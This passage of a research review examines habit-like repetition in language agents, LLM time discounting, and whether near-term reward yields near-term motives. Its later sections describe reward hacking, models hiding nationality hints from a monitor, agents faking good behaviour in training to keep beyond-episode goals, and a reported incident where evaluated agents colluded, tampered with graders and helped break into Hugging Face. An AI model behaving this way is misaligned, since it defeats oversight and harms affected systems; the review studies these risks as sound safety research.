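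With this penalty, Qwen3-8B repeated the old action less often. It also completed more tasks of kinds that weren't in its training, averaging 47.6% across the three environments compared with 42.5% after ordinary imitation. Qwen3-14B improved by about the same amount and Llama-3.1-8B by slightly less. The benefit largely disappeared when the other task was chosen at random, perhaps because the model could already distinguish a response about phones from one suited to, for example, washing a plate.

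A different version, used for reinforcement learning, takes some of the responses that scored below average, pairs them with a similar task, and makes them less likely for that task too. Success on unfamiliar kinds of task rose by 12.7 percentage points in the household and by about 4 points in each of the other environments, averaged over three runs. Repetition of the old action fell to 8.6% in the household, 1.1% in the science experiments and 28.4% in the shop. The household and shop rates are still well above those before training.

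### Is this a habit?

The replacement test resembles outcome devaluation in several ways. An action that used to be right becomes wrong because what is wanted has changed, while the situation stays the same. The researchers recorded only the next action, so the model couldn't learn from its mistake. They also tested the same models after brief and long training, as Adams and Dickinson's successors did with rats.

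Fine-tuning changed the models in a way that made them repeat the action more often. The history they were given can't explain the increase, because they saw the same history before fine-tuning and seldom repeated the action then. This comparison is needed because a model, unlike a rat, has a record in front of it of someone pursuing the old task, and it might simply be following that record.

A more serious difference is that the replacement test introduces a new goal, whereas devaluation only removes the value of an old one. Hardwick's experiment, in which people had to press new keys for familiar symbols, is closer to the replacement test. Rafei and colleagues' results suggest that findings about switching to a new response may not apply to stopping. To test only stopping in a language agent, researchers could tell the model that the user no longer wants anything from the shop, then see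 whether it still clicks "buy".

The imitation experiments also had no outcome to devalue, because the model had never received one. The reinforcement learning run used rewards, but the researchers changed the instructions rather than the value of the reward.

Liu and colleagues also measured the models' attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token draws on earlier ones. During fine-tuning, the models' responses attended less to the task description and more to the current situation. That fits a shift from goals to habits, but it doesn't prove that the models have a habit pathway. Tokens that come after the task description can carry information about it, so a model may use the task without attending to it directly. The researchers also measured attention and repetition on separate sets of examples, and they didn't change the attention to see whether the repetition would stop.

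Repetition is ambiguous in other tests as well. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) considers gauging an agent's determination by how many times it measures a block's height before settling on an estimate. But language models sometimes get stuck in a loop when they have to give the same output repeatedly, so an agent that takes a hundred measurements may be unusually thorough or may just be unable to stop.

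### A devaluation test for language agents

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) proposes an experiment to study compulsive behaviour that follows the animal version more closely. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder are more likely than others to keep responding for an outcome after learning that it is worthless. The two main explanations are that their goal-directed control is weak or that their habits are unusually strong.

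In the proposed experiment, a language agent learns through reward which response to give to each cue. One copy trains briefly and an identical copy trains for much longer. The researchers then make one outcome worthless by telling the agent or by setting that outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase. Finally, they present the cues again without feedback.

For example, one button might earn red tickets and another blue tickets, each worth a point. The agent then learns that red tickets are now worth nothing. If it keeps pressing the first button, the researchers can ask it which tickets that button gives, to check that it hasn't forgotten. They can also switch off the part of the network that links the cue directly to the response. Schulz and Scheuber set out what each explanation predicts for an agent that keeps responding.

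| Explanation | Brief and long training | Knowledge of which response earns which outcome | Switching off the link from cue to response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directed control | The agent keeps responding to a similar degree after both | Impaired | The agent still keeps responding |
| Excess habit | The agent keeps responding only after long training | Intact | The agent stops responding for the worthless outcome |

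Liu and colleagues' results look more like the second row. Repetition grew with training, and at least one model restated its new task correctly but then didn't follow it. But restating a task correctly doesn't show that a model has learned which action leads to which outcome, and nobody has tried the third test on these models.

Researchers would have to measure whether an agent knows its current goal, because agents can lose track of their goals. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift, asked agents managing simulated investments to state their goal after researchers switched it mid-task. Answers that had drifted from the goal in the original instructions nearly always combined the old and new goals, such as making high profits while keeping emissions low. An agent like that might keep buying the wrong shares because it was mistaken about its goal rather than out of habit.

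Another problem is that language models, unlike rats, have been trained on text about habits. A model might keep pressing after long training because textbooks describe that behavior. To check for this, Schulz and Scheuber would describe the training history in words to a copy of the model from before training. If this copy also kept responding, the experiment couldn't distinguish a habit from a prediction based on text. They consider the third test the most informative because it changes the network without changing the model's input text.

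It is also the hardest to carry out, since it requires an agent whose habits and goal-directed actions come from parts that researchers can tell apart. Some designers have built such parts into their agents. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) describes an agent with a control policy and a separate default policy. Han, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Habits and Goals in Synergy*, built one in which both kinds of action come from an internal "intention", which depends on the goal only in goal-directed mode. Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, gave a language agent a memory of everyday habits drawn from a list of 571, each with a cue and a strength, and a separate component that weighs these habits against the agent's plans.

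Switching off the habit component in one of these agents should remove its habits, but only because the designers built them in. The result wouldn't show whether ordinary reward training produces a similar division inside a language model. No published study appears to have run the full devaluation test on a language model trained by reward, and researchers have not yet identified a cue-response link in such a model that they could switch off.

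## Do language models discount the future as people do?

How much language models appear to discount the future depends on the test. On a questionnaire that researchers also give to people, recent models look several times more patient than people. Other tests make models look extremely impatient, and many models answer so inconsistently that no discount rate describes them.

### Asking a model whether it would wait

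Most studies copy the method used with people. A widely used questionnaire by the psychologist Kris Kirby has 27 choices, such as 31 dollars today or 85 dollars in seven days. Under the hyperbolic formula, someone indifferent between those two has a discount rate, k, of about 0.25 per day, and anyone who prefers to wait has a lower k. The break-even k varies across the questions, and researchers choose the k that fits the most answers.

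A model answers by producing a token such as "A" or "B". *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that the score a model gives each token can measure how strongly it prefers that option. If "A" scores 2 and "B" scores 1, a model that considers only those two tokens will pick "A" 73% of the time at the standard setting. Researchers can read these scores directly from open models, but with closed models they have to ask the same question many times and count the answers.

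Buchanan and Foster studied attitudes to risk in 12 models, but the problems they found also apply to patience. Moving an option to a different place in the list could change how much a model seemed to value it. Adding a third option that was clearly worse than one of the original two could change how strongly the model preferred one original over the other. The models' rankings were fairly stable, so these effects mattered mainly when two options were close in value, but those are the choices that determine k.

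The order of options can strongly affect a language model's apparent time preference. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered Claude Sonnet 4.6 a choice between 20,000 dollars in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. It chose the larger sum 94% of the time when that option came second, and 17% of the time when it came first. The average of 55% mostly reflects the order of the options, though it could be mistaken for a mild preference for waiting.

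Researchers also need to check that a model can do the task. *LLM economicus?* (2024) first tests whether a model prefers some money to none and values money less the later it comes. *EconEvals* (2025) tells the model which interest rate to use and checks whether its choices match that rate. A model that fails this test may be bad at arithmetic rather than impatient.

### From GPT-3.5 to reasoning models

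The first results suggested that models were less patient than people. In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choose between 1,000 "tokens", an invented currency, in one month and a larger number up to three years later. The interest for waiting ranged from 5% to 200% a year. They asked in 22 languages and listed the earlier reward first in half of the questions.

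GPT-3.5's choices depended on the length of the extra wait but not on the size of the reward, so no discount rate fits them. GPT-4 responded to the interest rate but discounted more steeply than people do. It became more patient when it had to reason step by step before choosing, though still less patient than people. Both rewards were at least a month away, so the experiment didn't measure a special preference for immediate money.

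*Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 now and some multiple of it later, then drew a discount curve from the points at which they were indifferent. GPT-4o's curve was close to a hyperbola, and a hyperbola fitted larger models better than smaller ones. These results exclude models whose choices were too inconsistent. The cause of a hyperbolic curve is also hard to infer from its shape, since in people it can come from uncertainty or mistakes in arithmetic, and a model could have learned it from human text.

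*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh et al., 2025) tested how easily an instruction could change a model's patience. Twelve models were given lists of choices, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and asked at which question they would switch to the later payment. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok 3 mini, chose the later payment much more often when told to be future-oriented than when told to be present-oriented. The difference was close to the largest the test could measure. These two also favoured later payments when playing a finance minister and earlier ones when imagining a national disaster.

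Most of the other models hardly responded to the instruction. Grok 3 gave the same answer every time, while a small Llama model's answers to the same question varied widely. GPT-4o tended to discount more steeply when told to be future-oriented. The two reasoning models did follow the instruction, and Mazyaki and colleagues count them as the successes. But if one sentence can move a model from one end of the scale to the other, the test is weak evidence of any preference the model itself has.

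Asking a model for a single switching point also hides inconsistency, because there are no other answers to compare it with. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) instead asked for individual choices and estimated how the chance of choosing to wait varied with the delay and the extra money offered. Most models, including several reasoning models, didn't show the orderly pattern that discounting predicts.

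### One model, two discount rates

Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave Kirby's questionnaire to several models and compared the results with his human data. They also asked two Qwen models to answer as heroin users.

| Who answered | k per day | Value today of 100 dollars in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| People dependent on heroin | 0.025 | 57 |
| People in the control group | 0.013 | 72 |
| Qwen3-4B as a heroin user | 0.0041 | 89 |
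| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 93 |
| Qwen3-8B, Claude and Gemini | 0.0016 | 95 |

All the models had a discount rate (k) below 0.005, between an eighth and a third of the control group's. The identical figures in the last row probably come from the questionnaire, whose 27 questions can distinguish only a limited number of rates.

The researchers then kept the immediate sum and the delay from each question but varied the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find where the model switched between them. Qwen3-4B switched in 26 of the 27 questions. The average k at those points was 0.076, thirty times the figure from the questionnaire. Even the median, 0.018, was higher than the control group's k. The model therefore looked five times as patient as people on the questionnaire and somewhat less patient than them on this test. The human figures come only from the questionnaire, so we don't know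 how much people's results would change on the second test.

Asking Qwen3-4B to explain its reasoning made it less consistent, leaving a switching point in only 10 questions. In one case, it chose 31 dollars today over 620 dollars in a week. When the later sum was 85 dollars, it had mentioned possible inflation as a reason not to wait. When playing a heroin user, it took 47 dollars today over 924 dollars in 160 days but waited for 925 dollars. It gave almost the same argument for taking the money today both times, so the argument can't explain why it waited for 925 dollars.

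Qwen3-8B made a different mistake. When answering as a heroin user, it chose to wait 117 days rather than take 54 dollars immediately, because waiting might help with impulse control. The heroin users in Kirby's study were less patient than the control group. The model seems to have drawn on advice about recovering from addiction.

### A payment that arrives too late

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also asked 30 models to choose between 20,000 dollars in six months and 100,000 to 500,000 dollars in ten years. They set a deadline and told the models to pick whichever payment would bring the most benefit by then. When the deadline was one, two or five years away, only the earlier payment could arrive in time.

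Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a version of Qwen3-4B that answers without a separate reasoning stage, chose the payment that would come too late 47 to 53% of the time. The split was close to even because the model nearly always chose whichever option was listed first, not because it weighed the two and found them about equal. When the researchers swapped the order, its answer changed in at least 94% of cases. The size of the later payment made almost no difference.

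The best models, including the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3, chose a payment that would arrive by the deadline 95 to 100% of the time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the Claude models did this with a simple rule, "under ten years, take the early payment", rather than by reasoning about the deadline. But the later payment would arrive at ten years, so a model that reasoned correctly would show the same pattern. Deadlines of 20 and 50 years, which both payments would meet, provide better evidence. At those deadlines, the smaller Claude models' answers began to depend on the order of the options, while Claude Opus 4.7 still took the larger payment at least 97% of the time. Moving the later payment to seven years, for example, would test whether the cut-off moves with it.

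GPT-5.4 also behaved more like someone weighing a delay against a reward. With no deadline, it chose the later payment 62.5% of the time when that payment was $100,000, a return of about 18% a year for the extra wait. It always chose the later payment when the amount was $300,000, a return of about 33% a year.

### When waiting has a cost

All of these tests ask about money that the model will never receive or spend. *EconEvals* explicitly tells the model that it is choosing for a user. A model could recommend waiting because most financial advice does, but still hurry through its own work.

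In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing behavior by having open models play a job-search game. Each day the player receives unemployment benefit and a job offer. The player can accept the offer and earn that wage every day from then on, or reject it, live on the benefit for another day and see a new offer. The player also has a small chance of dying each day.

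Suppose the benefit is 50 a day and every offer is equally likely to be 60 or 100. A player offered 60 can take it, or give up 10 today for an even chance of a job that pays 40 more each day. Waiting is better if the player's daily discount factor γ, which includes the risk of death, is above one third. Someone who takes the 60 therefore appears to have a γ below that. The researchers inferred each model's γ in the same way, from the lowest wage it would accept.

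The average γ for most models was between 0.2 and 0.8 per day. Even at 0.8, a wage ten days away keeps only 11% of its value, so someone who chose a permanent job this way would be very impatient. But the models' instructions were to maximise their lifetime income, so they had no reason to discount except for the risk of death. A low γ could therefore mean that a model misjudged the value of waiting, much as people in Enke and colleagues' experiment appeared impatient when they made arithmetic mistakes. Nearly all the models also sometimes accepted wages below the benefit, which impatience cannot justify.

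Larger models were more likely to have a clear lowest acceptable wage. Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, nearly always had one, while a Mistral model with 7 billion accepted almost any offer. The wording of the game changed γ substantially. Cook and colleagues rewrote it as a problem about when to sell a financial asset, partly because many language models recognised the job search as a well-known economic model. Mistral Small 3.1's γ was about 0.46 higher in the job-search version than in the asset version, while OLMo 2's was about 0.52 lower.

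Waiting costs the player income in this game, but the model loses nothing outside the story. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) tests delayed gratification in language models and also considers budgets for tool use, which agents face in their own work. There is also some evidence from training, where Ma and colleagues trained phone-app agents with a discount on each turn and the smaller ones learned to skip turns they needed.

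Researchers could test this more directly by giving a coding agent a limited number of turns and letting it use five of them to write a script that would speed up later tasks. They could vary how many turns the script saves and how soon. If the agent skips a script that saves 20 turns but writes one that saves 60, it is weighing the turns it uses now against those it saves later. If it never writes the script, it may be acting out of habit, or its goal may not extend beyond the current task.

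### Where the preference sits in the network

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also searched Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 for the components that carry its time preference. One of their methods was activation patching. They ran the model on two prompts that led to opposite choices, copied one component's activity from the first run into the second, and checked whether the second choice moved towards the first. Unlike a probe, this shows whether a component affects the choice.

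The methods that examined preferences pointed to layers 17 to 35 of a 36-layer network, numbered from 0. The attention component in layer 24 stood out in every method except probing. A probe worked best in layer 26, where it told short-term from long-term options with 99.2% accuracy. The same layers also carried information unrelated to time, such as whether mathematical reasoning contained an error, so they are probably not dedicated to patience.

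The model's activity also represented deadlines in order, from seconds to centuries. By the time the model was ready to answer, a simple preference for one option or the other had replaced much of this detail. So its failures with deadlines don't mean that it had no information about them. Similarly, Luo and colleagues found agents that represented a better move than the one they made.

The researchers then tried to change the preference by adding a vector, a fixed pattern of numbers, to the model's activity as it ran. The strongest setting they report, in layer 22, raised the average odds of a long-term completion over a short-term one by a factor of 3.4, from about 1.2:1 to about 4:1. The method had a weaker effect in layer 26, although the probe had detected the preference best there. Increasing the strength further made the model's output incoherent.

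The researchers built the vector from pairs such as "firefighting and troubleshooting" and "culture-building and capability development", so it may make the model favour strategic language without making it more willing to wait for a reward. With the vector, the model's advice to a struggling team put more emphasis on resilience and shared purpose, while with the opposite vector it emphasised deadlines and immediate communication. The researchers used another language model to score these answers and didn't check the scores against human ratings. Measuring the discount rate k with and without the vector would show whether it changes discounting too.

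Steering may also change more than patience. Leng and Nguyen (2025), in *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, found that steering models towards taking risks made them discount less steeply, and steering them towards caution had the opposite effect. They note that in people, caution tends to go with patience. The pattern in models would make sense if they treated a delayed payment as a gamble, since a cautious model would then prefer the money now.

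Cook and colleagues had mixed results when they steered models in the job-search game. A vector based on attitudes to risk could move Phi 4's γ across a wide range, up to about 0.85, but had no effect on Gemma 3. Vectors based on patience also had inconsistent effects.

### Text, imitation or reinforcement learning?

A model's apparent time preference could come from the text it learned to predict, the answers it learned to imitate, or the rewards it received later. Goli and Singh found some evidence that the text matters. Both GPT models were more patient in languages such as German and Mandarin, where speakers can talk about the future without a special tense. Some studies have found that speakers of these languages save more and plan further ahead. A model uses the same network in every language, so the difference probably comes from the text, although translating the questions could also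 have contributed.

Later training can also set a preference. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model towards chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched each target. Because they did this deliberately, their result doesn't show that ordinary training has the same effect. Cook and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that training models to satisfy users makes the models impatient, because users like quick, direct answers.

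To separate these explanations, researchers would have to measure the same model before and after each stage of training. The closest comparison is in Cook and colleagues' study, which included Phi 4 and two versions of it trained further in reasoning. One of these, Reasoning Plus, also received reinforcement learning. The table shows their statistical model's estimate of γ for each version in typical conditions.

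| Version | Job-search wording | Asset wording |
|---|---|---|
| Phi 4 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Phi 4 was less patient than the two reasoning versions when looking for a job, but more patient when selling an asset. The version with reinforcement learning had a lower γ than Phi 4 Reasoning under one wording and a higher one under the other, but both differences were only about 0.1. Estimates for one model under one wording typically had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3. The reasoning versions also played less consistently, and the researchers could estimate γ for them less than half as often as for Phi 4.

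Rios-Sialer and colleagues' results also allow a comparison of Qwen3-4B without its reasoning stage and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which are the same size but had different later training. With no deadline, Qwen3-4B chose the ten-year payment 99% of the time and the Instruct version chose it 96%. With a two-year deadline, Qwen3-4B still chose it 82% of the time, even though the payment would arrive too late, while the Instruct version took whichever option came first. The difference in training seems to have changed how the models used a deadline more than their default preference for the larger sum.

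Neither comparison includes a model trained only to predict text, since Phi 4 and Qwen3-4B had both already been trained to follow instructions. No published study appears to have measured discounting in the same model after text prediction alone and again after each later stage of training.

Such a study looks feasible. The developers of OLMo 2 have published copies of the model from different points in its training. Researchers could compare the scores each copy gives to the earlier and later options, even if a copy hasn't yet learned to answer questions. If k was already low after text prediction and stayed low, the text would be the most likely source. If k changed only after reinforcement learning, the rewards would be a better candidate. The researchers would need to use several wordings, because further training appeared to make Phi 4 more patient or less patient depending on the wording.

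## Does training on near-term reward produce near-term motives?

Suppose a developer trains a coding agent in sessions of 50 turns and rewards it at the end for each test its code passes. Nothing that happens to the code after turn 50 can change the reward. The developer set this training discount, but nobody directly set the time horizon of the agent's motives. We infer that horizon from the discount when we reason, plausibly, that the agent will care about the tests and not about whether the code still works next year.

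Training on near-term reward might produce near-term motives because training strengthens whatever led to reward, and concern for next year's users earns nothing extra. That concern can also reduce reward. For example, an agent that has it might spend ten turns writing instructions for future maintainers, run out of time and pass 8 of 10 tests, while an agent that works only on the tests passes all 10. Over many sessions, training will weaken the concern, or at least its effect on how the agent uses its turns.

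But if the instructions took no extra time, both agents would earn the same reward, and training would favour neither. The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that the agent won't give up much reward within a session for later outcomes. It may still want those outcomes. Even this conclusion assumes that training ignores everything after the session, which isn't always true.

### When a short-sighted learner looks patient

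A learner is myopic if its training counts only the immediate reward (γ = 0). Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, built a game to test whether such learners behave myopically. At each step the agent either cooperates or defects, without seeing its previous action. Cooperating lowers its current reward by 0.5 but raises its next reward by 1.

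| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent that always cooperates averages a reward of 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Cooperating is worthwhile if the discount factor γ is above 0.5. At γ = 0 the agent should always defect, and simple learners nearly always did.

The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still had a γ of 0, but in large populations they often learned to cooperate. A learner that had just cooperated had a higher reward when the learners were compared, so its copies spread.

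Q-learning, which stores an average value for each action, could go wrong even without competition. With γ at 0 and occasional random choices, it cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs. If cooperation and defection were equally likely on the previous step, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But a learner that tends to repeat itself mostly cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, and defects after defecting, which earns −0.5. The more it repeats itself, the more it values cooperating relative to defecting, because it credits its present choice with the benefit of the previous one. An observer would infer a γ above 0.5 from this agent's choices, although its designers set γ to 0 and it makes no predictions about the next step.

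Krueger and colleagues mostly prevented this by moving each learner to a different copy of the game at every step, so that another learner benefited from its cooperation. The same remedy failed in a simulated news service. There, recommenders with population-based training predicted readers' clicks more accurately but also changed readers' interests faster, even though their task was only to predict the next click.

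These are tiny learners in games designed to expose the problem, but the distinction they illustrate applies to larger systems. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates the "intuitive episode", the unit developers choose to call an episode, from the "incentivized episode", the period over which an action's consequences can affect training. The two can differ in language models. If predicting one token counts as an intuitive episode, the incentivized episode is longer, because training also rewards a model for computing things early in a text that help it predict later tokens. Developers who train several versions of a model and keep the best add another round of selection, though Carlsmith expects its effect to be much weaker than that of direct training.

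### Different motives can earn the same reward

Carlsmith sees several ways for long-term motives to arise even if no later consequence affects training. One is that goals don't have time limits by default. A model that has five minutes to solve each maths problem may learn the goal of solving the problem, with no time limit. If it can never affect the problem after five minutes, that goal produces the same behaviour as the goal of solving it within five minutes. The model may also measure time in tokens or steps, so a limit learned in training may not correspond to any period of calendar time.

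His main argument on the other side is that pursuing long-term goals can reduce a model's reward. A model that spent its five minutes writing a public appeal for someone to solve the problem within the next century would get no reward. Developers can create such conflicts deliberately. They could offer a coin-collecting agent fewer coins now in exchange for more after the episode, then train it to refuse.

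This becomes less reliable once the agent understands how its training works. An agent that wants as many coins as possible over all time might turn down the trade, because accepting would lead the developers to change its goal. It would then behave exactly like an agent that cared only about the current episode.

An agent with such a goal has a reason to do well in training. Carlsmith doubts that training could lengthen an agent's time horizon for that reason, but he doesn't rule it out. Training works through small changes, and in the simplest case each has to increase reward by itself. Extending an agent's concern from five minutes to six is unlikely to give it a new reason to please its developers. He compares the agent to a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future. It's hard to see how a tiny change in the strength of the man's brain connections could make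 him devote himself to the distant future.

Longer episodes directly pressure an agent to consider a longer but still limited period. With month-long episodes, an agent loses reward if it neglects the fourth week, but not if it neglects the following year. Carlsmith nevertheless thinks training agents for long-term tasks makes motives that extend beyond the episode more likely, whether developers use long episodes or encourage long-term planning with short ones.

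Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) describe the problem more generally in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. In their model, a pattern inside the network gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. They identify three broad kinds of motive that could earn the highest possible reward. The table applies these to the coding agent and adds a test from the paper, in which developers credibly promise to reward something useless or harmful.

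| What the agent wants | Why it writes code that passes the tests | What it does if promised a high reward for useless code |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in this episode | Passing tests earns reward | Writes useless code |
| Influence years from now | Doing well leads developers to keep it and put it to use | May refuse, to look trustworthy |
| A mixture of narrower things, such as passing tests and tidy formatting | Together, these aims happen to earn reward | Depends on which aims the situation brings out |

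Since reward doesn't determine which of these motives an agent learns, other factors must. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that training may favour motives that are simple to represent or that need little reasoning. Working out how today's code will bring influence in ten years takes extra reasoning, which counts against the long-term motive. But many different long-term goals would lead an agent to do well now, so there are more ways to end up with one. The text a model first learned from also matters. Many current models finish reinforcement learning without exploiting flaws in the reward that would have earned them more, because they never tried to.

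The same training can leave models with different motives, depending on the text they were trained on earlier. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed this with models that had already learned to predict ordinary text. They trained the models on synthetic documents discussing a "Model Spec", a description of how the model should behave, and then fine-tuned them to behave well. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which spec the documents had discussed. The experiment concerned values in general, not time horizons, and this kind of fine-tuning usually relies on examples of good behaviour instead of reward.

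### Does reward become the goal?

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and that it is usually a mistake to assume an agent trained with reward will want reward. On this view, rewarding a robot for picking up trash builds routines for recognising trash, seeking it out and putting it away. The robot may end up wanting a clean room without wanting the reward.

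In methods like GRPO, the reward determines how much training changes the network's weights, but the model doesn't need to receive the reward as input or represent it.

If Turner is right, we can't infer the time horizon of an agent's motives from when the episode ends and the reward stops. A robot that wants the room clean has no obvious reason to stop caring about the room at that point. Alternatively, its routines might apply only to trash that it can see now.

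Turner's critics reply that some agents do aim at reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target* mentions the writer Gwern's argument that this is true of a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. It's clearly true of an agent that predicts the total reward from each possible plan and picks the highest, because its designers built reward into the way it chooses.

Mallen and Shlegeris give another reason why reward might become an agent's goal. An agent that only wants to pass tests has nothing to guide it when a task has no tests, but one that considers what will earn reward can also do well on unfamiliar tasks. Varied training should therefore strengthen an interest in reward. If developers use only a few kinds of reward, however, one narrow motive for each may be enough. Turner's prediction that agents will not come to value reward above all else seems too strong, but the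 weaker claim that they need not is hard to dispute.

An incident in the summer of 2026 shows how hard this question is to answer. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes an OpenAI evaluation in which about 1,200 agents worked on cybersecurity tasks in separate environments. The agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An independent investigation found that much of the agents' activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them rather than at solving the tasks.

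We would expect such attacks on the grader from agents that want reward, but an agent that wants to pass a task might make them too. The investigators also found agents that refused to take part, and some that helped others without benefiting themselves. As Brennan and colleagues point out, none of this establishes how the agents acquired their behaviour.

*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (2026) considers whether an agent that does want reward is more likely to want it only for the current episode or for other episodes as well. Text about AI tends to refer to a model by one name, as if all its copies were a single individual. A model that learned from such text might therefore count the rewards of other copies as its own.

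Training would discourage a model from caring about other episodes only if episodes affect one another. For example, developers might reward a model in a second episode for admitting that it exploited a flaw in the first. A model that cares about future episodes might keep quiet so that the developers don't fix the flaw, and it would lose the reward for honesty. If episodes never interact, caring about its copies in other episodes doesn't reduce a model's reward, so that motive may survive training.

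The essay tentatively gives a 55% chance that a reward-seeking model in the near future would care only about the current episode. The remaining 45% includes a 25% chance that the model would deliberately behave well in training to protect its concern for what happens beyond the episode. These figures are subjective estimates, but they fall well short of the near-certainty that the original inference suggests.

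### How people come to save for retirement

Training on near-term reward doesn't necessarily produce near-term motives. Human learning relies partly on dopamine signals that predict reward only seconds ahead, yet people save for decades. This example doesn't show how much of a person's concern for the distant future comes from those signals.

A woman who starts paying into a pension at thirty does so through planning and language, not because saving for old age has already benefited her. Her society also helps by rewarding long-term behaviour in the near term, as when her parents praised her for saving her pocket money or her employer adds to her payments.

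If she couldn't plan or use language, praise might still teach her a habit of saving, but it couldn't lead her to open a pension for reasons she had only heard about. Rats and monkeys have similar dopamine signals, and there is no sign that these lead them to prepare for old age. The parallel shows that a short teaching signal is compatible with long-term motives in a learner that can plan and learn from others, but not that the signal would produce those motives in a learner without these abilities.

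Dopamine is also only part of the process that shaped people. Evolution selected human drives by how many descendants people left, which depends on events over whole lifetimes. This selection acted much like the competition in Krueger and colleagues' game, which favoured cooperation among learners that were individually myopic. Some long-term human concerns, such as parents' attachment to their children, may come more from this slower selection than from what individuals learn from reward.

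The distinction between what trains an agent and what it wants also applies to people. In slides on what reward corresponds to in natural agents, de Font Reaulx notes that theorists want reward to be both simple enough to match innate signals, such as a sweet taste, and something that a person is trying to achieve. The two differ for the woman with the pension, because praise may have helped to train her but she wants security at seventy.

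Some people adopt very long-term goals only after reflecting on their various impulses and deciding what they really value. Carlsmith thinks AI could do the same but warns against expecting it. Many people never reflect this way, and those who do often still choose short-term goals. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) names reflection as the most important thing the selection model leaves out.

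### Teaching foresight one step at a time

Developers can also reward a single step for its expected long-term effects. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, trained agents with what they call myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the later rewards in the episode. MONA credits it only with

immediate reward + approval

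where approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The training has a γ of 0, and any foresight that it teaches comes from the overseer.

MONA is meant to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps. Reward hacking is when an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It received one reward for writing correct tests and another for passing them.

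Suppose the problem is to add two numbers. The tests 2 + 3 and 1 + 4 are both correct, but code that always returns 5 passes both. Say that easy tests like these earn a reward of 1 and lead to code that earns another 1, while thorough tests earn 1 and lead to code that earns 0.7. Ordinary training credits writing the easy tests with 2 and the thorough ones with 1.7, so it favours easy tests. MONA credits both with 1, so it favours neither.

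Over ten runs with each method, ordinary training earned high rewards but produced code that did badly on a separate, thorough set of tests. MONA earned lower rewards and produced better code, although both methods used the same scores.

In a second experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them using only the rewritten version. The researchers rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while income minus expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, the ordinarily trained model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's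 did not.

The result depended on the overseer judging the action without seeing its outcome. When the researchers instead calculated approval by letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task and scoring the copy's decision, the hidden hints returned. Approval based on outcomes brings back the later rewards that MONA is meant to exclude.

In a third experiment, an agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole, but it could earn extra reward by blocking a camera and pushing in a second box. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original data that agents with neural networks cheated in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training. With MONA, they never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

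That version had a perfect overseer. When Heath replaced it with one that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour, the best agent still never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. This agent was also trained for only about 1,500 steps, compared with around a million, so it may not have learned the task. Because it rarely finished the task, it had little chance to show whether it would cheat.

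These experiments show that training with γ at 0 can produce far-sighted behaviour, but not what motive lies behind it. A coding agent trained this way might want approval for each step, or it might want the lasting code that earned the approval. Carlsmith gives the example of a company that rewards a model in the short term for actions that seem likely to increase long-term profit. If the company judges well enough, the model that earns the most reward may be one that really aims at long-term profit, in which case near-term reward would have produced the long-term motive the company intended.

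Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes the incentive for multi-step hacks but doesn't guarantee that an agent won't attempt them, since the agent may have acquired other motives elsewhere. Mallen and Shlegeris add that judging steps instead of outcomes does nothing to remove an agent that behaves well to gain influence later, because approval serves that agent's purpose just as reward would.

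### Does a trained motive carry over to new situations?

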